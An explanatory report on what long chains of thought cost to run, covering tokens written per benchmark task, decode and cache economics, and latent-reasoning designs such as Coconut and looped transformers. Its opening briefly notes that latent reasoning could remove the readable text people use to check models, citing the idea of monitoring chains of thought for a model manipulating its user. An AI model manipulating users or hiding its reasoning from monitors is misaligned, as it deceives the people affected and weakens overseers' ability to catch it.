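# The inference cost of long chains of thought, and what latent reasoning could save

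## What a chain of thought is and where its cost comes from

A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a large language model writes while it works towards an answer or an action. Reasoning models do this routinely, and by late 2026 most of the leading language models are reasoning models. The text costs money because a computer has to run the model's network again for roughly every word or part of a word, and on a hard problem the intermediate text can be many times longer than the answer. This is a cost of inference, which means running a finished model, rather than of training, which means making one.

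Several research groups have built models that do some of their intermediate work in the numbers that pass through the network, without writing it out. This is called latent reasoning, and part of its appeal is lower cost. The size of the saving matters because a large one would give developers a motive to drop the readable text, which lets people check models. OpenAI wrote in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it might one day monitor the chain of thought for signs that a model is manipulating its user.

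### One question, from prompt to answer

Before a language model can process text, software splits it into tokens, the units that language models read and write. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single character. For English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough average of four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. Common words tend to be single tokens, while rare ones are split into several. In an example from *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), "trumpet" is one token and "flugelhorn" is four: "fl", "ug", "el" and "horn". The short question "A train leaves at 14:50 and takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive?" is about twenty tokens, though the count varies by a few between models because they split text differently.

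The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. One run through the layers is called a forward pass. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position in the text use information from the positions before it. The stack outputs a vector called the hidden state at the last position, and the model uses it to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next. *All About Transformer Inference*, from How To Scale Your Model, explains that each token a user sees streaming onto the screen is usually a separate call to the whole model.

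Suppose the model replies immediately with "16:25." That takes about five tokens, including the invisible one that marks the end, and each token requires one forward pass. If the model first writes "95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes. 14:50 plus 1 hour is 15:50. 15:50 plus 35 minutes is 16:25," it adds about 40 tokens, which raises the number of passes from about five to about 45 for the same answer. These additional tokens are called reasoning tokens. The output tokens consist of the reasoning tokens, the answer, and any commands the model writes to use external tools.

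The model handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it can process all twenty tokens of the question in parallel because they exist before it starts. This single pass also produces the first token of the reply. The remaining tokens come from the second phase, decode. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) describes decode as passing the token from each step through the model to produce the next one, until the end marker appears. The model therefore can't compute a token before the previous one exists. Apart from its first token, a chain of thought is generated entirely during decode, when it is harder to keep the chips fully used.

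Attention also takes up memory. For each token, every layer computes two vectors, a key and a value. Attention uses the key to measure how relevant that token is to each later one, and adds in the value in proportion. Neither vector changes as the text grows, so the software stores them in the KV cache. Without the cache, the model would have to process the entire text again at every step, and the work of writing *n* tokens would grow with *n*² in the ordinary layers and *n*³ in attention. With the cache, it grows with *n* and *n*². *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) reports a cache size of 500 kilobytes per token for Llama-3.1-405B, a big open model from Meta. The train question with its forty reasoning tokens therefore occupies about 30 megabytes, and a chain of 20,000 tokens would occupy 10 gigabytes. Attention has to go through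 the whole cache again for each new token, so a long chain of thought requires more passes through the model, and the late passes take more work than the early ones.

### How reasoning models arose

Chains of thought began as a prompting trick. In 2022, researchers found that adding "let's think step by step" to a question improved a model's answers. *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*, a review of developments in 2025, treats this as the early form of the technique. Models then wrote out their steps only if the user asked.

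On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained to write out a chain of thought before answering. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and whatever earned a reward is strengthened. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics examination for strong American high-school students, with one attempt at each, against 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. Accuracy rose with the amount of training and with the time o1 spent reasoning on each problem. Longer reasoning uses more tokens, so the extra accuracy makes each answer more expensive. OpenAI plotted accuracy against computation on a logarithmic axis, where a steady climb means that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the computation.

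Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how it trained a first model, R1-Zero, with rewards for only two things: a correct final answer, which a program could check, and a layout that put the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. Although length was not rewarded, the average response grew steadily during training to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, while the model's score on AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Late in the run, the developers raised the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and length jumped. It seems that under this kind of training, the model wrote more because writing more got more answers right.

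R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the developers added a reward for keeping to one language and found that it lowered performance slightly. This loss is separate from the compute needed to generate the tokens.

Reasoning is now a standard part of new releases, and so is an effort setting, which makes the same model reason for longer or shorter (Raschka, 2026, *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*). OpenAI's guide for developers lists seven possible values, from "none" to "max", though each model accepts only some of them and GPT-6.2 Astra rejects "none". Anthropic's *Effort* describes five levels for its Claude models; in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning is always on. Google Cloud documents levels from "minimal" to "high" for the Gemini 3 family. According to Tinfoil, which hosts open models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 always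 reason, and do so at the maximum unless the customer asks for less. With several of the best models, then, a customer can shorten the chain of thought but can't switch it off.

Anthropic calls the effort setting a behavioural signal and warns that it is not a strict budget. At low effort, a model still reasons if a problem is hard enough, and it also makes fewer and terser tool calls. The setting's commercial purpose is clearly to help customers reduce costs. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) introduced the setting in the context of business customers' growing concern about expensive AI bills.

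### The three factors of the bill

The cost of reasoning is a product of three numbers:

cost of reasoning = reasoning tokens per task × cost per token × number of tasks

If a model writes 5,000 reasoning tokens per task at $10 per million tokens (both figures are invented), the reasoning costs five cents per task, or $50,000 for a million tasks. Halving the number of tokens per task, the price per token, or the number of tasks halves the total.

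OpenAI warns that a lower price per million tokens, the middle factor, may not mean a lower total cost, because models differ in how much they write. People who compare models often look only at this factor because it is the one on the price list. The first factor, the number of tokens, can vary widely even within one model. In late 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran Gemini 3 Flash on its tests with reasoning on and then off. *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems* reports that the model used 160 million tokens with reasoning and 7.4 million without, a ratio of about 22, and scored 71 with reasoning and 55 without.

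"Cost per token" can mean either what the provider spends on chips and electricity to produce a token or what the customer pays for it, and the two can differ widely. Reducing the provider's cost saves the customer money only if the provider passes the saving on. The factors also affect one another. A longer chain raises the average cost of its tokens, because the model has to read a larger cache for each new one, and cheaper reasoning may lead people to run more tasks.

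Shorter text and lower effort settings reduce the number of tokens, while better chips reduce the cost of each token. Latent reasoning changes both, and may lower one while raising the other.

### Two forms of latent reasoning

One argument for reasoning without text is that the model loses information each time it picks a word. Its hidden state is a vector of thousands of numbers, which may represent several plausible next steps or uncertainty about which is right. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) describes how decoding reduces this state to a single token and discards the rest. A second argument is that text contains filler. In the train example, words such as "is" and "plus", which make the sentences readable, contribute little to the arithmetic, but each requires a forward pass like any other word.

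One remedy is to let the model reason without choosing a word at each step. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) built Coconut, a system that feeds the last hidden state back as the next input, in place of the vector for a chosen word. They call this hidden state a continuous thought. A special marker opens the latent phase, the model runs for several passes without producing text, and a second marker returns it to ordinary writing for the answer. They trained it on written chains of thought, replacing the written steps with continuous thoughts in stages, starting from the front. Each continuous thought, or latent step, still takes one forward pass, but six of them might replace the forty written tokens in the train question.

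The other remedy is to do more computation before each word. A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times for every token, which deepens the computation without lengthening the text. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called Huginn, which has two layers that take in the text, a core of four layers that repeats, and two layers that turn the result into a prediction. Each repetition of the core receives the previous repetition's output and the original input. The user can choose the number of repetitions, *r*, when running the model. Each token then goes through 2 + 4*r* + 2 layers, which is 8 for one repetition and 132 for 32. Such a model could in principle work out the train's arrival time within the passes that produce "16:25", with no written or latent steps in between.

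*State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) describes Coconut as carrying hidden states horizontally, from one position in the text to the next, and loops as adding computation vertically, at a single position. A design can combine the two. The model in *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) passes a fixed set of 64 latent vectors through the same network twice before it starts writing the answer.

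### Fewer tokens need not mean less computation

For continuous thoughts, a latent step takes about as much compute as a written token, so counting only text tokens overstates what latent reasoning saves. A better measure is the step ratio, which is the number of generation steps a latent method needs, both latent and text, divided by the number of text tokens they replace. Replacing forty tokens with six steps gives a ratio of 0.15. Using forty latent steps instead would give a ratio of 1 and save almost no compute, even though the chain of thought would no longer be written out.

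The token count can be even more misleading for a looped model. Not counting the prompt, Huginn runs 45 × 8 = 360 layers to write out the train calculation in 45 tokens with one repetition of the core for each. It runs 5 × 132 = 660 layers to give the five-token answer directly with 32 repetitions for each token. The direct answer is a ninth as long but takes almost twice the computation. At that setting, looping saves computation only if it removes more than about fifteen of every sixteen tokens, which might be possible for a chain of thousands of tokens but not for a short one. Geiping and colleagues acknowledge that their model, which has 3.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), uses as much computation at its highest settings as an ordinary model with 50 billion.

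Memory use also complicates the comparison. Geiping and colleagues count lower memory use among the advantages of their approach, because it avoids the very long texts that a chain of thought produces. But *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that standard software stores separate keys and values for every loop, so the cache for each token grows with the number of loops. Which effect is larger depends on how much text the loops replace and whether they can share one cache, which Huginn's design allows.

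## How many tokens reasoning models write per task

Leading reasoning models write tens of thousands of tokens on an average benchmark task, and models with equal scores can differ widely in how many they write. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. At maximum effort, Astra wrote 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 5.1 wrote 78,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Those counts are equivalent to about 20,000 and 58,000 words of English prose.

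These figures include tool calls and answers as well as the chain of thought. They are averages over tasks ranging from factual questions to office projects with hundreds of steps, so they depend heavily on which tasks the index contains and how the firm averages them.

### How Artificial Analysis counts tokens

The current index, version 5.0.1, has nine tests. The largest, AA-Omniscience, asks 3,000 factual questions. AA-Briefcase, at the other extreme, has 91 tasks, in each of which the model must produce finished documents from a collection of spreadsheets, interview transcripts, emails and other business records. Artificial Analysis normally uses the token counts reported by the company that runs the model, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

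The firm has calculated tokens per task in two ways. When it introduced the measure in June 2026, with version 4.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) divided the total number of output tokens by the total number of tasks. By version 4.3 it had switched to a weighted average, which Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Non-reasoning)* describes. The firm now averages each test separately and combines the averages, using the same weights as for the score:

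tokens per task = sum over all tests of (weight of test × output tokens in test ÷ number of tasks in test)

The change matters because the tests differ so much in their number of tasks. In version 5.0.1, AA-Omniscience has 58% of the 5,156 tasks and AA-Briefcase has less than 2%, but each has 15% of the weight. A simple average therefore mostly reflects the factual questions in AA-Omniscience, while a weighted one gives the long projects in AA-Briefcase much more influence.

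The two methods give results for GPT-6 Astra that differ by a factor of about five. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model wrote 54.3 million output tokens on the version 5.0 tests at maximum effort. That is about 10,500 tokens for each of the 5,156 tasks, or somewhat fewer if the total includes repeated attempts. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* defines time per task as output tokens divided by output speed, so multiplying the time by the speed gives the weighted average. Astra took 19.2 minutes per task at 45 tokens per second, or about 52,000 tokens. Another Artificial Analysis measurement, 22.2 minutes at 39 tokens per second, gives the same result. The higher figure is a better guide for a business that uses the model for long projects, and the lower one for somebody who mostly asks it questions.

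### Figures for the leading models

Open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, tend to write more than closed ones. The table below shows tokens per task on version 4.1, at maximum effort, from the Brooks Review blog's August comparison, *How much intelligence does a dollar actually buy?* (2026). The figures for GLM-5.2 and Inkling come directly from Artificial Analysis. Brooks Review estimated the others by dividing each model's total tokens by an inferred count of about 2,700 tasks, so the ratios between these estimates are more reliable than their absolute sizes.

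| Model | Developer | Type | Output tokens per task (v4.1) | Score (v4.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | closed | about 37,000 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | closed | about 32,000 | 60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | closed | about 26,000 | 59 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | open | about 48,000 | 57 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.AI | open | 43,000 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | DeepSeek | open | about 78,000 | 50 |
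| Inkling | Thinking Machines | open | 25,000 | 41 |

Three of the four open models wrote more than any of the closed ones and scored lower. Inkling wrote the least and had the lowest score. Among the open models, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote almost twice as much as GLM-5.2 and scored a point less. In April 2026, on a version of the index before 4.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a similar gap between two open models that scored close to Google's Gemma 4 31B. Qwen3.5 27B wrote 98 million tokens over the whole index, and GLM-4.7 wrote 167 million.

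On the newer version 5.0, Astra wrote 54.3 million tokens in total and scored 57, while the median for models in its price range was 65.4 million tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a total of 110 million and a score of 50, apparently for the second-highest effort setting, at which that model did best. Fable 5.1 thus wrote about twice as many tokens as Astra, compared with almost three times as many per task on version 4.3. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the lead on version 5.0.1. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra uses 22% fewer output tokens than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, OpenAI's own test of professional work.

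Joining figures from different versions into a trend would be a mistake because the tests changed. In version 4.1, the heaviest tests were GDPval-AA, a set of professional tasks; Terminal-Bench, in which the model uses a computer's command line; and a banking test. Version 4.3 used a harder edition of Terminal-Bench and replaced the banking test with 657 tasks in simulated business software (Artificial Analysis). Version 5.0 dropped GDPval-AA along with a scientific coding test and a test on long documents. It added FrontierCode, in which the model changes the code of open-source projects, and a set of scientific tasks.

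These changes can greatly alter a model's figures even when the model stays the same. When Fable 5.1 was released, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it wrote 143.7 million tokens at maximum effort on version 4.1.1. Dividing by Brooks Review's 2,700 tasks gives about 53,000 tokens per task. On version 4.3, the same model at the same setting wrote 78,000 per task. Its score fell from 66 to 57 to 53 in about a week as the firm moved from version 4.1.1 to 4.2 and then 4.3, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. Astra's total fell from 60 million tokens on version 4.3.2 to 54.3 million on version 5.0, while its weighted average per task rose from 27,000 on version 4.3 to about 52,000.

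Rankings within a version are more informative. On version 4.2, too, Astra wrote less than most of its rivals, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it used tokens more efficiently than almost every other model near the top.

### Reasoning on and off

Running a model on the same tests with reasoning on and then off gives a rough measure of how much text the chain of thought adds. Gemini 3 Flash wrote about 22 times as many tokens with reasoning on, on the version of the index in use in late 2025. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, the research group Epoch AI put the increase at 10- to 20-fold.

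Reasoning at maximum effort increased GPT-6 Astra's token output only about fivefold. Without reasoning, Astra wrote 12 million tokens on version 4.3 of the test suite and scored 45. With maximum-effort reasoning, it wrote 60 million on version 4.3.2 and scored 53, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. The two versions contain the same ten tests, with minor revisions to at least two, so the comparison is close but not exact.

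The smaller ratio probably has more to do with the tests than with the model. A model that doesn't reason writes little on short-answer questions, but a test that asks for a working program or a finished report requires it to write commands, code and documents anyway, so reasoning adds proportionally less. Astra also seems concise for a leading model, which would lower the ratio further. The effort setting matters too, and at low effort Astra wrote only 10.3 million tokens on version 5.0.

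With reasoning switched off, a model can still work through a problem step by step in its visible reply. Some of the 12 million tokens may therefore be chain of thought, which would make the true effect of reasoning larger than the ratio indicates. However, under its current rules, Artificial Analysis lets a reasoning model write as much as its developer allows but stops models without reasoning at 16,384 tokens. If any replies hit that limit, the count with reasoning off is too low and the ratio is too high.

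The same comparison gives a rough estimate of reasoning's share of the output. Artificial Analysis combines reasoning and answer tokens in its headline counts, although it separates them when calculating the cost of a task. If the other text stays the same length with reasoning on, reasoning makes up about 95% of Gemini 3 Flash's output and 80% of Astra's. The estimate for Astra could be too high, because a model that reasons may also take more steps and write more tool calls. It could be too low if the model wrote out its working in its replies when reasoning was off.

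Latent reasoning can replace only the reasoning tokens. Tool calls and answers must remain text because programs have to run the calls and people have to read the answers. If reasoning makes up about 80% of Astra's output, a latent method that removed every reasoning token would still leave a fifth of the output, and the latent steps would offset part of the saving.

### Single questions and agentic tasks

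In *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* (2025), Nous Research, a company that develops open models, compared how many tokens models use to answer a single question. The tests covered knowledge questions, mathematics problems and logic puzzles. Reasoning models sometimes spent hundreds of tokens on a knowledge question with a one-word answer. Open models generally used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to ten times as many on simple knowledge questions. The gap was widest on the questions that needed the least reasoning, which suggests that much of the extra text was unnecessary.

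Artificial Analysis separately measures single replies by averaging the number of reasoning tokens over 60 prompts on mathematics, science, coding, business and personal matters. It assumes 2,000 reasoning tokens for any model it has no figure for, according to its *Benchmarking Methodology*.

The wait before an answer also gives an estimate of how many reasoning tokens a model writes. In the firm's speed tests, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort took about 200 seconds to produce the first token of its answer, long enough to write about 9,000 reasoning tokens at 45 tokens per second. At low effort the wait was three seconds, long enough for about 150. These are rough upper estimates, because the wait also includes the time to receive and process the prompt.

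Agentic tasks, in which the model uses tools, can take far more tokens because the model works in turns. In each turn, it processes the instructions and the record of what has happened so far, often writes some reasoning, and then writes a tool call, such as a command to open a file. Software runs the call and adds the result to the record for the next turn. A model that wrote only 500 reasoning tokens per turn (an invented figure) would write 12,000 over 24 turns and 30,000 over 60.

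GPT-6 Astra averaged 24 turns per task at maximum effort on GDPval-AA v2, a test that Artificial Analysis adapted from an OpenAI collection of tasks from 44 occupations. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 45 turns, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 both averaged 60. The test allows up to 250. In version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis's index, AA-Briefcase allows 500 turns and AutomationBench-AA, which uses simulated business software, allows 50. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk on the economics of AI models, gives a range of 20 to 100 turns for agentic work.

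The number of turns may explain much of the difference in tokens per task between Astra and Fable 5.1. Fable took 2.5 times as many turns on GDPval-AA and wrote 2.9 times as many tokens per task on version 4.3 as a whole. If the other agentic tests followed the same pattern, the two models would write similar amounts in each turn. But GDPval-AA was one of ten tests and had 10% of the weight, so this is only a guess. Latent reasoning could shorten the text within a turn but would not by itself reduce the number of turns.

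Fewer turns can also mean worse work. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the index overall, but its rating was about 45 points lower on GDPval-AA v2, which compares models' finished work head to head. Artificial Analysis reported the lower rating alongside Astra's low number of turns, but didn't establish that one caused the other. A model that stops early has less chance to check its files and correct mistakes.

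The record grows with every turn, so the model processes far more text than it writes. In the version 5.0.1 tests, Astra processed 1.68 billion input tokens and wrote 54.3 million, a ratio of about 31 to 1. Much of the input in agentic tests is text the model already processed in earlier turns, which can include reasoning from those turns if the software keeps it in the record.

### Why the averages can mislead

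A typical task may take far fewer tokens than the average of 52,000, because a few very long tasks can raise an average sharply. Nine tasks of 10,000 tokens and one of 200,000, for instance, average 29,000. Astra's token use on version 5.0 does vary between tasks. If every task took the same amount, its simple and weighted averages would be equal, but they differ by a factor of five.

The length also varies when a model repeats the same task. Models choose tokens partly at random, so one attempt may reach a solution quickly while another pursues a wrong approach and has to start again. Artificial Analysis averages out some of this variation by running some tests three or five times, but it runs AA-Briefcase only once. That test has just 91 tasks and carries 15% of the weight, so a few unusually long attempts could noticeably change a model's average.

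Token counts are also imperfect for comparing models because models split text differently. When Artificial Analysis measures speed, it counts every model's tokens with OpenAI's tokenizer. For the index, it normally uses each provider's own count, so 1,000 Claude tokens and 1,000 GPT tokens may represent different amounts of text. This can't explain a gap as large as the one between Astra and Fable 5.1 on version 4.3. If Astra's tokens averaged four characters, Fable's would have to average less than one and a half to explain it. But a difference of 10% or 20% between two models could come entirely from how they split text.

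The figures for Fable 5.1 also include some text by other models. When Anthropic's safety systems flag a request, Anthropic redirects it to Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. These models wrote about 4% of the output tokens on version 4.1.1, which is too little to affect the comparison with Astra much.

A more serious limitation is that outsiders can't count the reasoning tokens of the main closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic don't normally show customers the full chain of thought. Customers may get a summary, and they are billed for the number of tokens the company reports. They can roughly check that number against the waiting time, but they can't tell what the tokens contained or whether the model wrote several chains at the same time. If the count fell, they also couldn't tell whether the model had learned to write more concisely or the developer had replaced part of the hidden text with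 latent steps that it didn't bill for. In the second case, the computation might have hardly changed.

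## What one more reasoning token costs to compute

The cost of a reasoning token depends mainly on how many users share each run of the model and how much earlier text the model attends to for each user. In the example below, producing a million tokens on the same model and chips costs $0.18 when the chains of thought are short and the server is full, and $4.48 when each chain runs to 100,000 tokens.

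### One decode step

A server normally collects requests from many users into a batch and produces one new token for each of them per step. At each step, the chip reads the model's parameters from memory once for the whole batch, but it has to read each user's KV cache separately because each one is different. It also does about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each new token. In an ordinary model, all the parameters are active.

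A chip can calculate and fetch data at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

compute time = 2 × active parameters × users ÷ chip speed

memory time = (weight bytes + cache bytes of all users) ÷ memory bandwidth

step time = the larger of the two

cost per token = chip price per second × step time ÷ users

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can fetch data. According to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026), Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. With a single user and weights stored at two bytes each, decode needs only one operation per byte, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Serving users together in a batch lets the chip do more work with each read of the weights. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that serving users one at a time can cost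 a thousand times as much as batching them.

Batching doesn't reduce the amount of cache read per user, because each user has a separate cache. With long contexts, decoding therefore stays limited by memory bandwidth however large the batch is.

### The cost of a whole chain

Suppose a model reads a prompt of *n* tokens and then writes a chain of *N* tokens. To write the *i*-th token, it has to read about *n* + *i* cache entries. Over the whole chain that comes to *nN* + *N*²/2 entries, ignoring a negligible remainder. Each token also carries an equal share of the cost of reading the weights, so

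cost of chain = *aN* + *b*(*nN* + *N*²/2)

*a* = chip price × weight bytes ÷ (bandwidth × users)

*b* = chip price × cache bytes per token ÷ bandwidth

Here *b* is the cost of reading one cached token once. The formula holds as long as memory time exceeds compute time. With many users and very short contexts, compute takes longer than memory, and the chain costs roughly *aN*, where *a* is chip price × 2 × active parameters ÷ chip speed. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives a cost of the same form, with terms proportional to output length, prompt length times output length, and output length squared.

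Doubling the chain about doubles its cost when chains are short and batches are small, because the *a* term dominates, but can almost quadruple it when chains are long and batches are large, because the *b* term dominates. The two terms are equal when the average context, *n* + *N*/2, equals the weight bytes divided by the product of the cache bytes per token and the number of users. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, that average context is 427,000 tokens divided by the number of users. After a prompt of 2,000 tokens, the terms are equal at a chain of about 57,000 tokens with 14 users and about 2,700 tokens with 128 users.

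One way to avoid the squared term is to stop the context from growing. In *Reasoning Cache* (2026), the model reasons in several turns and passes only a summary from each turn to the next. If attention dominates the compute, ten such turns take about a tenth as much compute as one unbroken chain of the same total length.

### A worked example

This example uses Llama 3 70B on a server with eight H100s. Its published architecture is simple, and although it isn't a reasoning model, the cost depends only on the model's dimensions. Singh gives 140 gigabytes for the weights, at two bytes per parameter, and 327,680 bytes of cache per token. For each chip, Singh gives 80 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. The price is $2 per chip-hour, the rate Erdil (2025) uses in *Inference economics of language models*.

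The remaining assumptions are simplifications:

- The prompt is 2,000 tokens long, and all users are writing chains of the same length but have reached different points in them.
- The server reserves memory for each user's complete chain, and all memory not holding weights is free for caches.
- The chips reach their rated bandwidth, never wait for one another and are never short of requests.
- The model uses standard attention and writes one token per forward pass.

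With these numbers, reading the weights once takes 5.2 milliseconds, and every extra 1,000 tokens of context adds about five cents to the cost of a million output tokens. The table gives the cost of one chain, first with 14 users sharing the server regardless of chain length, then with as many users as the server's memory allows.

| Chain of thought | Cost with 14 users | Part due to cache reads | Users that fit | Cost with a full server | Time to write, full server |
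|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | $0.0018 | 8% | 508 | $0.00018 | 21 seconds |
| 30,000 tokens | $0.077 | 36% | 47 | $0.043 | 7.5 minutes |
| 100,000 tokens | $0.45 | 63% | 14 | $0.45 | 24 minutes |

With 14 users at either length, a chain that is 100 times as long costs 250 times as much. If the server is full at each length, the longer chain costs about 2,500 times as much, because memory has room for fewer users. The cache for a finished chain of 100,000 tokens and its prompt occupies 33 gigabytes, so the eight chips can hold only 14 users, who split the cost of reading the weights. *Gossamer* (2026) describes the same two effects of long reasoning: the caches limit how many users a chip can serve at once, and they slow down each step.

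The capacity figures are somewhat low, because most serving software now allocates cache memory in small blocks as the text grows, which Singh calls the default in production. At any given time, the average chain is only half generated, so up to twice as many long chains could fit.

The costs, however, are optimistic. Erdil assumes that chips sustain about 75% of their rated bandwidth, which alone would raise every cost and time in the table by a third. His full model also includes the time the chips spend exchanging results. For Llama 3 70B on eight H100s with 127 users, it gives $0.52 per million tokens, of which reading the weights at full speed would account for only $0.18. The real cost for short contexts could therefore be two or three times what the simple formula gives.

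Lower hardware prices, however, would reduce the costs. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* estimates that in July 2026 an H100 cost a large cloud company $1.17 an hour to own, and the newer B200, which has 2.4 times the bandwidth, cost $1.73. At those prices, the costs with 14 users would be 42% lower on H100s and 64% lower on B200s.

Sadhukhan and colleagues give the cache a much larger role. They calculate that once a model writes more than 4,096 tokens, attention takes 10 to 1,000 times as many resources as the work on the parameters. They assume enough users that each one's share of reading the weights is negligible, which leaves only the arithmetic on the parameters. On the same assumption, the ratio in the example would be about 12 for the 30,000-token chain and 36 for the 100,000-token chain. But eight H100s can't hold that many long chains, so the weights still account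 for a large share of the total. A bigger cluster sharing one copy of the weights would come closer to their result.

### Why writing costs more than reading

Prefill processes tokens in parallel, so a single read of the weights serves thousands of tokens even for one user. This keeps the chip's arithmetic units running near full capacity. Decode produces only one token per user from each read.

In DeepSeek's service, an output token took about 2.2 times as much server time as a new input token, based on figures the company published for 24 hours in February 2025. According to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, each server handled about 73,700 input tokens per second during prefill or wrote about 14,800 output tokens per second during decode. Of the input tokens, 56.3% were cached from earlier requests, which leaves about 32,000 new input tokens per second.

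Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* gives a total cost of $87,072 for the day, at $2 per chip-hour. With eight chips to a server, the two rates account for this total almost exactly. Output comes to about $50,000, or $0.30 per million tokens, and new input comes to $0.14 per million. The gap between the two costs per token is narrow because DeepSeek served many users at once and the average context was only 4,989 tokens. Chains of tens of thousands of tokens would widen it, unless the model limited cache reads.

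### Waiting for one token after another

Decode is serial, so a long chain also takes a long time to generate. DeepSeek's users received 20 to 22 tokens per second, and at that speed 30,000 tokens take about 24 minutes. *Lil* (2026) cites measurements in which 32,000 tokens took tens to thousands of seconds, mostly because of decode.

Adding chips speeds up generation only up to a point. Splitting the weights across more chips makes them faster to read, but the chips spend longer exchanging results after each part of each layer. Erdil calculates that, ignoring cost, Llama 3 70B with one-byte weights and a small model to guess upcoming tokens reaches its top speed of 189 tokens per second on 24 H100s. Even at that speed, a chain of 30,000 tokens takes more than two and a half minutes.

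Providers can also generate each user's text faster by making the batch smaller, but then each read of the weights serves fewer users. SemiAnalysis measured this for DeepSeek R1 on a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and replies of about 1,000. At the slowest of three speeds, the rack handled 1,507 requests at a time, and a million tokens (input and output together) cost $0.18. At the fastest, it handled about 132 requests at a time, and a million tokens cost $1.06. Slow generation also occupies memory for longer, since a user's cache has to stay there until the chain is finished.

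### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large open models, including DeepSeek's, split most of their parameters into groups called experts and use only a few of them for each token. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) analyses a model patterned on DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion per token. The model needs about half as much arithmetic per generated token as Llama 3 70B, although it is almost ten times as large.

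The saving in memory reads is much smaller, because different users need different experts. The model has 256 experts in most layers and picks eight for each token. By Erdil's formula, if the experts were chosen at random, a step would use 3% of them with one user, 36% with 14 users and 87% with 64. A large batch therefore reads nearly all the weights, and *a* is low only if enough users share them. At one byte per parameter, this model needs almost five times as many users as Llama 3 70B to get its weight reads per user equally low.

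It can fit them because its cache takes up only 70 kilobytes per token, less than a quarter of Llama's. *Think Before You Grid-Search* calculates that reading the weights takes about 10.5 milliseconds per step for 64 users with 8,192 tokens of context each, on 16 Nvidia H20 chips. Reading the cache with sparse attention takes 2.3 milliseconds.

### Smaller caches and sparse attention

Sparse attention reduces *b* by reading only the parts of the cache that seem relevant. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a small component called an indexer scores every earlier token, and the main attention reads only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. The indexer still processes the whole context, so a squared term remains, but with a much smaller coefficient. The cache doesn't shrink, so this method makes steps faster without making room for more users.

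Selecting which tokens to read takes time, which limits the speedup. *Inference Time Context Sparsity* (2026) reports that reading a hundredth of the tokens made attention on an H100 about four times as fast, including the time spent on selection. In *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, Ho, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) let the model select tokens by naming, in its written reasoning, the sections of a document to read next. This cut the number of cached tokens read by 46% for Google's Gemma 4 31B and by 20% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, and lowered accuracy by one to two percentage points.

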